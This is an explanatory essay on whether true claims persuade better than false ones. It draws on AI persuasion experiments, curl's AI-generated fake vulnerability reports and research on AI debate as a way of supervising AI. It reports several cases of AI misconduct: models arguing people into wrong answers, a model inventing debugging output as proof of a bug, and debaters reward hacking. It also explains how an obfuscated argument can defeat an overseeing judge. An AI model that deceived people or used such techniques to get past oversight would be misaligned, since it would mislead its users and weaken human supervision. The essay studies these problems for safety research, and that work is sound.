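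Outside the laboratory, misleading people with true statements (paltering) may be more common than making up facts. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* responds to readers' counterexamples and defends the view that outlets from the *New York Times* to Infowars very rarely make up facts, and mostly mislead by reporting true ones without their context. The post offers an opinion based on cases and doesn't count how often each method occurs.

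Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, it could persuade people without making many false claims. Costello and colleagues ranked the conversations in which it argued for a theory by the average accuracy of its claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second. People heard different theories and had different conversations, so this comparison is less reliable than one that randomly assigns the speaker's accuracy, but it is consistent with Allen and colleagues' result.

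### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions have a right and a wrong answer, whereas conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for false conclusions and whether a news article is slanted is partly a matter of opinion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. They earned money for correct answers and were not allowed to search the web. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

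People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, accuracy was 78.0% and 62.4%, respectively.

People went along with Claude far more often when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, but people working alone already preferred right answers by a similar margin. Liu and colleagues report that people agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference of about 43 points. People working alone chose right answers 70.2% of the time and wrong ones 29.8%, a difference of 40.4 points. The accuracy figures, which allow a direct comparison with people working alone, give a smaller difference for Claude. People gave 82.4% right answers when it argued for the right one and 44.9% wrong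 answers when it argued for the wrong one, a difference of 37.5 points. By that measure, Claude's arguments slightly reduced people's existing preference for right answers. Since each persuader argued for the right answer about half the time, the two accuracies can be averaged. Average accuracy was just under 69% with Claude and 70.2% with a human persuader, no better than that of people who heard no arguments.

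Liu and colleagues point out that 70% of answers were already right, so a truthful persuader had only 30% left to correct, while a deceptive one had 70% to turn wrong. Claude corrected 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 of every 29.8) and turned 22% of the right ones wrong (15.1 of every 70.2). By this measure, truth does almost twice as well. But the comparison favours truth, because many of the people who were right knew the answer and were hard to persuade otherwise, while many of those who were wrong were probably guessing.

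Comparing odds is another way to allow for this problem. At 70.2% correct, the odds of a right answer are 2.36 to 1. Claude's arguments for the right answer multiplied these odds by 2.0, to 4.68 to 1, and its arguments for the wrong answer divided them by 1.9, to 1.23 to 1. For the human persuaders, the factors were 1.5 and 1.4. By this measure, arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally strong. The same data therefore show a small disadvantage for truth, a large advantage or almost none, depending on how one allows for the starting point. Liu and colleagues recommend that future experiments use questions that people answer correctly about half the time, which would remove most of the disagreement between the three measures.

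In a follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the model's arguments lowered people's accuracy on average. People working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of the last two is 70.7%, almost 5 points below the score for people working alone.

The main experiment also shows that a speaker's skill can support false conclusions as well as true ones. Claude was more persuasive than the humans on both sides. It raised accuracy by 4.4 points more than they did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered it by 7.3 points more when arguing for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues think Claude's confident wording may explain part of its success, since it used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, and such words were associated with more agreement.

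Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers declined by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers did not change significantly. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where Claude argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. People chose the answer Claude was arguing for 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Human persuaders' success did not decline in the same situation. The quiz takers seem to have used questions they could check to decide how much to trust Claude on those they couldn't. This protects them against later lies, but if they trust the speaker less in general, they may also reject some of its true answers. Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, so these findings are more tentative than the main results.

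### More claims and less accuracy

Persuaders can affect what people believe about the facts, even when arguing for a political opinion with no agreed right answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction they gave the models was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Adapting the argument to the individual listener added less than one point.

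The researchers then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to increase persuasion more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide information, and fewer than ten under the other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the instructions and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One of these methods was to generate at least a dozen replies and send the one that a second model predicted would change the listener's mind the most. Like training on human approval, this rewards a reply for its effect on the listener rather than its truth.

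A model can become more persuasive as it becomes less accurate, even if its false claims have no effect. Suppose it makes ten claims in a conversation, nine of them true. When told to provide more evidence, it makes 24, of which 18 are true, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. If each true claim moves opinion by 0.3 points, the model still becomes twice as persuasive, moving opinion by 5.4 points instead of 2.7. This pattern therefore does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, since they could be a by-product of having to find so many claims. Testing whether they add anything would require comparing true and false claims while holding their number constant.

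An AI does not always become less accurate when it persuades. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used AI conversations to change support for political candidates. Costello and colleagues cite it among the studies that found little evidence of falsehoods in what the AI told people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how listeners respond to inaccurate claims. It compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

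Most of that lead seems to come from how much the AI models wrote. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had returned for another round after coaching. The debaters were therefore at a disadvantage because they could not type fast enough, rather than because they lacked skill in the ordinary sense.

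Across groups of speakers, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot. Listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of the claims were inaccurate. This is the best evidence so far that people in a fast conversation cannot filter out false claims, but it is only correlational, because the experiment did not randomly assign which claims would be false. The experiment also does not compare true and false conclusions, because the issues were questions of policy.

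In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in changing beliefs permanently, since arguments against conspiracy theories produced more very large changes in belief than arguments for them. Testing this would require a follow-up with people who had heard arguments for true and for false conclusions.

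### Why the results differ

Freedom to invent evidence is the best-supported explanation, because Costello and colleagues varied it deliberately. Truth had no measurable advantage on average when GPT-4o could lie, and a small one when it could not. A false conclusion usually has less real evidence behind it, but a speaker who can invent evidence no longer has that handicap. The listener must also be unable to recognise the inventions. In experiments by Fay and colleagues, false messages did worse than true ones even though people were free to make things up.

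The topic may account for that difference. Supporters of a well-known conspiracy theory have spent years collecting odd details and answers to obvious objections, and an AI model trained on their writing can use all of this material. A volunteer who has to make up something false starts from nothing. Listeners also know more about some topics than others. Most people know enough about current affairs to find many false stories implausible, but few know how much metal rainwater should contain.

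What listeners believe beforehand affects how much an argument moves them. Suppose someone thinks a true conclusion is 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. An argument for it that triples the odds raises their belief to 92%, a gain of 12 percentage points. An equally strong argument against it cuts the odds to a third and lowers their belief to 57%, a loss of 23 points. The false side therefore seems twice as persuasive. If the listener had started at 20%, the true side would have seemed twice as persuasive. Costello and colleagues avoided most of this distortion by choosing people who were unsure, so their results may not apply to people with firm opinions, whether right or wrong.

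Length probably matters too, because a listener has little time to think about each claim in a conversation that contains 40. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a single 200-word message from the same model. But neither these experiments nor the others tested whether the extra length helps false conclusions more than true ones. Short messages do not guarantee an advantage for truth either. Viewers of the half-minute videos that Gneezy and Serra-Garcia used could hardly tell the true ones from the false, since they had little to compare the stories with.

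## The cost of making a bad argument and of refuting it

An opponent could contest the 40 or so claims that an AI model makes in one conversation, but refuting a claim often takes longer than making it. In January 2013 an Italian programmer, Alberto Brandolini, said that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it", or roughly ten times as much. He had not measured this, so the factor of ten is a figure of speech. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show. The remark, now called Brandolini's law, became popular after someone posted a photograph of his conference presentation on Twitter in 2014.

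### The Gish gallop

Debaters exploited this asymmetry long before it had this name. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) advised biologists not to debate creationists in public. She called the creationists' usual method the "Gish Gallop", after Duane Gish, their best-known debater. The speaker talks for 45 minutes or an hour and raises far more points than the opponent has time to answer. The points need not be false, and a later definition of hers, quoted by NCSE, the American science-education organisation she used to direct, describes the speaker pouring out information "accurate or not".

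One of her examples is a creationist who says in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous palaeontologist, thought the fossil record did not support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast species change, not whether they evolved, and that a scientist's fame doesn't make a claim true. Scott adds that even if the biologist answers several such points, listeners will wonder about the rest.

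She draws on experience rather than an experiment, and she gives another reason why biologists did badly, which is that most of the audience had come to support the creationist, sometimes by church bus. The biologist might therefore have lost even with unlimited time.

### A time budget

Suppose a claim takes 1 minute to make and 10 minutes to refute, and each side has 30 minutes. The first speaker makes 30 claims, the second refutes three, and 27 go unanswered. Longer speeches don't help. With three hours each, the first speaker makes 180 claims and the second refutes 18. When both sides have equal time,

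share of claims left unanswered = 1 − (time to make a claim ÷ time to refute it).

The effect of the 27 unanswered claims depends on how the judge scores them. If the judge counts each one against the opponent, the first speaker wins 27 points to 3. An honest opponent would then do better to ignore the claims and make 30 of her own. If the first speaker ignores hers too, neither side refutes anything, and the debate doesn't help the judge decide who is right.

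The judge could instead pick three of the 30 claims at random after the speech and ask the opponent to answer only those, which she can just manage in her 30 minutes. If half of the claims are false, the sample will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only three are false, it will do so 28% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a generally unreliable speaker, but it will usually miss a single false claim on which the rest of the argument depends.

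Under a third rule, one exposed falsehood discredits everything else the speaker said. The opponent can then pick the weakest claim and spend 10 minutes on it. If she has a 5% chance of being able to decisively refute each claim, she will catch a speaker who makes three claims 14% of the time and one who makes 30 claims 79% of the time, so a gallop becomes risky. But the rule also penalizes honest speakers who make many claims. A speaker who makes an innocent mistake in 2% of claims has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in a speech of 30 claims.

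Listeners seem to follow this third rule only when they notice the falsehood. The quiz takers who stayed confident that Claude had answered one question wrong agreed with it less on later questions. But people in fast conversations hardly noticed which speakers were less accurate.

The arithmetic also holds only if every claim needs its own refutation. Scott proposed debates on one topic at a time, with 10 minutes for the claim, 5 for the reply and 2 for a final word. If each refutation takes 10 minutes, the opponent could use the 5-minute reply to answer only half of one claim out of ten, so the short turns alone would make the problem worse. The narrow topic may help, because ten related claims are more likely to rest on the same mistake, and one explanation could then refute several.

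### When refuting is cheaper

In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Nobody could prove or disprove it for almost two centuries. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm this in a few minutes. One counterexample refuted a claim about infinitely many numbers, and checking that counterexample is far easier than finding it was.

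The advantage reverses for claims that something exists. One example proves such a claim, but refuting it requires ruling out every place where an example might be. In general, a claim is easy to refute if the speaker has committed to something specific that the listener can test.

| Claim | What it takes to refute it | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every member of a group has some property | One member without it | Low, once someone has found the exception |
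| This timetable has no clashes | Reading through it to find a clash | Low |
| This file makes the program crash | Running the program on the file | Low |
| There is a flaw somewhere in the program | Ruling out a flaw everywhere | High |
| These suspicious facts point to a cover-up | Supplying the missing context for each fact | High |
| A famous expert doubts the theory | Explaining what the expert meant and why fame isn't evidence | High |

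Time is not always the obstacle, since some long arguments have a flaw that nobody can find at any affordable cost.

### False vulnerability reports at curl

A false report of a security flaw in a program is easier to refute if it comes with a file that is supposed to make the program crash, because a developer can try the file. If the report only describes the flaw in convincing technical language, the developer has to study the code to show that the flaw isn't there.

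The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed figures on the work involved in making and refuting bad arguments. Phones, cars and televisions contain curl, so a serious flaw in it could affect many people. From 2019 the project paid anyone who reported a genuine one. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by curl's founder and lead developer, refutes a report written by an AI model. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the debugging output offered as proof.

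Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" of this kind and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. The other 75% or so were neither genuine nor obvious slop, though he suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too. Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirms, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the 15% rate of earlier years. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

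Stenberg doesn't say how long the reporters took, but his slides describe asking an AI model for a security problem as almost free. If a reporter spent five minutes on a report, the team took 18 to 144 times as long to answer it, so Brandolini's factor of ten would be too low.

The curl project first tried to punish the senders. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that May, Stenberg said reporters would have to declare whether they had used AI, and the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help. A ban is a strict form of the rule that one exposed falsehood discredits the rest, and it works only if the judge can recognise the speaker next time. But people could open a new account on HackerOne, the platform curl used for reports.

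Stenberg (2026) then announced, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, so even a report with a 1% chance of success was worth about $11 to the sender. He decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because it would also deter people with genuine findings. He thought the money explained much of the problem, but it can't explain all of it, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no comparable increase.

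Proposed changes to curl's code had caused much less trouble than written claims of flaws, because nobody had to look at a change until it had passed about 200 automated tests. The project had no such tests for the claims.

When curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, no longer paying for reports, the fabricated ones had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15–16% of reports described genuine vulnerabilities, although nearly every reporter now used AI. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he told colleagues that the main reason for the improvement was better tools, since many projects that didn't use HackerOne had seen the same change. That seems plausible, but curl had stopped paying only weeks earlier, and its own figures can't show how much each change contributed.

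Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May more than one report was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025. In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports, true or invented. In October, Stenberg's weekly note (2026) described several days with about ten new reports each. From 26 October the project asked people to submit less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them.

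A good report can take even longer to assess than a bad one, according to Stenberg's October slides. A developer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist as soon as they look for the function. If the report is accurate, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit the fault. So the burden comes from checking every report, not only from refuting the false ones.

### Whether AI makes refutation cheaper

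AI can help people check claims as well as make them, but in the time-budget model the share of claims that go unanswered depends only on how long it takes to refute a claim relative to making one. If AI makes both tasks ten times faster, the first speaker makes 300 claims in half an hour, the second refutes 30, and 90% still go unanswered. If making a claim becomes 100 times faster and refuting one only ten times faster, 99% go unanswered.

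The time curl's team takes to assess a report has not visibly fallen. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* puts the time at between a few hours and several days in September 2025. Stenberg's slides of October 2026 still give hours to days per issue, although the team had added AI tools for analysing and reviewing code in the meantime. These ranges are rough, and the reports have become harder to dismiss, so the tools may have saved time that the figures don't show.

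AI models have become good at finding faults but remain poor at judging how much they matter. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers found when they went through them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance.
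- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had things backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

So 91% of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11% identified an actual vulnerability. The project had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which accounts for some of the gap. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers still had to check them, and according to the Japanese trade publication @IT (2026), they accepted one.

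Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate by the security company Contrast Security for a scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The estimate is only illustrative, because the company assumed that each finding would take an engineer 30 minutes to review.

An AI model could do the first round of reviewing. Suppose it screens 100 reports, of which five are genuine, and misjudges 10% of the genuine reports and 10% of the others. The team would have to read 14 reports instead of 100, but would miss one genuine vulnerability in ten. Whether this is worth it depends on how much damage a missed vulnerability can do. The 10% error rate is optimistic if current models screen reports no better than they write them, because the screening model would have to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary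 bugs, and Anthropic's scanner got that distinction wrong 36 times out of 45.

AI more reliably makes bad arguments easier to refute when it changes what the listener has to check. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that bug reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program or file that triggers the fault. Making one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A developer can run it to see whether the fault is real, without trusting the report. But the same reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, so AI also gives developers more to read. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

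Outside software, few claims come with anything a listener can run to check them. An AI model can write a rebuttal of a political or medical claim in seconds, as one did for the conspiracy theories that GPT-4o had promoted. But a listener who doubts both the claim and the rebuttal then has two texts to check.

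## Long arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

The curl developers could usually settle a disputed report within a few days. Some arguments take longer to refute, because even a skilled opponent who knows that the conclusion is false cannot find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (December 2020) and reported that people could construct them in ordinary language about ordinary physics. Such arguments were the problem they could not fix when they tried to turn debate into a workable method of supervising AI.

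### Debates about physics puzzles

The project began at OpenAI in 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one debater who understood physics honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most 10 minutes to read the debate. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, an advantage for truth of over 80 points.

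The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.) The team later accepted only judges who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably not solve the puzzle themselves.

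In free-form debates, even clever judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. The team therefore made the debaters focus on a single disagreement. Each wrote an argument of two to four claims and objected to the other's claims. A disputed objection could become the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round.

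Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. He supports this by saying that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the next round is about that count. The dishonest debater now says that two of his five are from 6 to 10. The judge only has to check those few numbers to see that 7 is the only prime among them.

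But "between" might include 5. Then there are two primes, 5 and 7, although the dishonest debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. He can include 5 when the judge looks at the count and exclude it when the judge looks at the total. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air inside it and sometimes didn't.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent. The copy is saved at the moment the opponent made the statement, so it doesn't know what happened later. If the copy says that "between" excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count. If it says that "between" includes 5, she attacks the addition. If it keeps changing its answer, she shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so for human debaters the researchers suggested questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the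 debate.

Another rule dealt with debaters who steered the discussion towards pointless topics. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. The rule depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is, so that they can give up points several times and recover them all by exposing it, while a dishonest debater keeps losing points without finding anything.

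### When the honest side does not know where to look

Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe had more pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

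A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But the team didn't want judges to compare two whole arguments, because they couldn't do that in a subject they didn't understand.

Another puzzle involves a ball attached to a pole by a string. In the familiar version, the string winds round the pole, and the question is whether the ball speeds up as it gets closer. Without friction or gravity it doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, which changes the ball's direction but not its speed. It is easy to get this wrong by comparing the ball to a skater who spins faster when she pulls in her arms.

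A dishonest debater who relies on the skater comparison will lose to a good opponent, because the comparison works only if the string pulls towards the centre of the pole, and it actually pulls towards a point on the surface. He would also lose if he divided the motion into a hundred short stretches and claimed a tiny gain in speed for each, since the opponent could refute every claim with the right-angle argument. He has to divide the question so that the opponent's knowledge doesn't help her find the error. For example, he might make dozens of claims about the tension in the string, the forces on the pole and how each affects the other. She would still know that the ball keeps its speed, so some claim must be false, but she couldn't use the right-angle argument to work out which.

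Barnes and Christiano wrote a branching argument of this kind about the ball. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every claim, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it. A reader noticed that the honest debater assigned probabilities like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and doubted every part equally. The reader also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and learned that nobody had tested this systematically.

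### How to hide a flaw from yourself

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano show this with a construction from logic. Suppose both debaters know that a claim F is false. The dishonest one picks some other claim, A, which both think is as likely to be true as false, and argues in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one step is wrong, step 2 if A is true or step 1 if A is false, and the opponent has to guess which. The dishonest debater can then defend each step in the same way with a new fifty-fifty claim, which makes four steps with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps and still only one error. An opponent who picks a branch at random each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error.

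In a debate about physics, a dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. The claim should also be one an honest debater might make. After doing this many times, he has either ended up defending something true or collected enough false assumptions to support his answer.

### The same complaint from both sides

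The honest debater can reply only that some step must be wrong. A judge can't treat that as a refutation, because a dishonest debater can say it about any long argument for a true conclusion. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one speaker says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost always correct if it is flawed.

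Rejecting long arguments would mean rejecting many honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the same kind of puzzle, the arguments had about 30 claims each, with less than half of each argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Small doubts like these add up over a long argument. If an argument depends on 100 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be 99.9% sure of each step.

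The judge also can't dismiss an argument just because it isn't the one that convinced the speaker. An expert may recognise the right answer from long experience and have to make a different, longer argument for a layperson.

### What checking a few steps achieves

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the judge has time to check five, chosen at random. If one step is wrong, the judge finds it 5% of the time. If 20 steps are wrong, the judge finds at least one of them 68% of the time:

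1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68.

Suppose a judge checks 5 randomly chosen steps of a 100-step argument and accepts the argument unless a mistake turns up. The judge will always accept a sound argument, but will reject a flawed one 5% of the time if it has one flaw and 68% of the time if it has twenty. Truth's persuasive advantage is therefore 5 percentage points in the first case and 68 in the second. With a single flaw, the advantage rises to 100 points if an opponent knows where the flaw is and can show it to the judge. An opponent who has to guess does no better than the random sample. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flaw without help, the judge would have to check 95 steps.

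A few checks are therefore more likely to expose a false conclusion if it requires many mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking five of the 66 at random will reveal a mistake at least 79% of the time. If the debater instead counts only 50 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and five checks will find it only 10% of the time.

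Li and colleagues also prove that, under any debate rules, finding flaws in such fragile arguments takes a large number of questions if the debaters and the judge can consult human judgment only one question at a time and know nothing else about its structure.

### Easy questions with hard parts

A debater can be certain of the answer to a question but unable to answer the smaller questions it consists of. For example, if a number *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power of *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't show what its factors are.

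The prime factors of 91 (7 and 13) take only a moment to find. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, although a computer can confirm almost instantly that the number isn't prime. Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who says that it has no prime factors, then picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by halving the range roughly a thousand times, and so solve a problem whose difficulty much of modern cryptography relies on.

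The honest debater can still win this debate, because a proof that the test for primes works is fairly short. She can tell the judge that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than the factors, so her opponent's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence than her own failure to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano accept this and use the example only as an illustration. An argument is properly obfuscated only if the honest side cannot convince the judge of such a difference. The honest debater on the ball puzzle may feel that her opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from solving many physics problems, and she can hardly prove to a layperson that it is right.

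*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the general difficulty, which is that a dishonest strategy that needs little computation can force the honest side to solve a computationally intractable problem. The original theory of debate avoided this by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly the conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

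Debate loses much of its appeal when neither side can locate the flaw in an argument. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and explaining each one would take another 1,000 steps. Writing out every explanation would take a million steps. If the opponent can point to the wrong step, the debaters only have to write out the original 1,000 and the 1,000 that explain the disputed one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses a two-level scheme of this kind to show that the saving can disappear if neither side knows which step is wrong, because the debaters may then have to explain all of them.

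### How common such arguments are

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. In the interview a few months later, Barnes said they had written several of these arguments and found them convincing on review, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the method works. She was still pessimistic. The evidence from people therefore consists of examples that the people who wrote them could not easily refute. Other physicists, or the same people with more practice, might have done better at refuting them.

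In 2025 Barnes suggested that her recipe might fail for many claims, because it relies on assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. A dishonest debater needs a large supply of subclaims that are relevant, uncertain to both sides and consistent with everything else he has said. He can produce them easily by dividing a range of numbers. Most subjects are more connected, so a lie about one part is likely to contradict something the opponent knows about another.

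She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Suppose a debater has five independent lines of evidence, each with a 90% chance of being right. An argument that needs all five to be right has a 59% chance of holding, while one that needs any three has a 99% chance. The second argument is also easier to check. If it fails, at least three of the five lines must be wrong, so a judge who checks one at random will find a mistake at least 60% of the time. For the ball, the honest debater could add a separate calculation of the turning force and a film of a real ball to the right-angle argument. This helps only if the lines are independent, because a false assumption shared by all of them could make them all wrong at once.

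Some knowledge may not permit any compact argument. For example, an AI that has learned a language only from texts in that language may be able to translate it correctly but unable to set out its reasons for a judge, because they are spread over an enormous number of sentences, most of which it no longer remembers. Still, an opponent defending a wrong translation might soon contradict himself. The discussion of the 2024 post also raises a milder and probably more common case, in which a speaker gives the best answer found so far and knows that more work might improve it. An opponent with more time can often win such a case by finding the better answer, whereas extra time on RSA-2048 achieves nothing until someone finds a whole factor.

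The disagreement is partly about what a solution has to achieve. A judge can avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes said in 2025 that she had always seen the difficulty as letting honest long arguments win. When only a long argument supports a conclusion, a judge who ignores all long arguments is no more likely to accept it if it is true than if it is false. Later debate rules restrict how debaters may divide up a claim, and are meant to restore some of truth's advantage on such questions.

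### Looking for the problem in trained AI debaters

A false answer may win a debate because the judge overlooked a good refutation or because the honest model never had the right answer, so a win alone does not show that an AI has learned to obfuscate. Researchers would first have to show that both models reject the false conclusion when asked about it separately. They would then have to show that the honest model, when it searches for the flaw, does no better than chance, even with several times as much computing power. They would also need to locate the flaw through an exhaustive check and confirm that the judge recognises it when shown. The evidence would be strong if, as training continued, the dishonest model won more often and its arguments got longer while the honest model got worse at finding their flaws.

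No published experiment with trained AI debaters appears to have shown this combination, and some recent results are encouraging. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained to win mathematical debates before an AI judge became more accurate as the judge's ratings rose, while a single model trained to please the judge soon became less accurate. If obfuscation had been an easy way to win, the debaters' accuracy would probably have fallen too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also found that debate did better than consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge was capable enough. But steps in these subjects are unusually easy to check, so a debater has a good chance of finding the flaw.

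Training can also fail without obfuscation. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in a format where one player makes claims and another, the estimator, judges how likely they are. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. These failures are serious, but they did not require an argument with a flaw that neither player could find.

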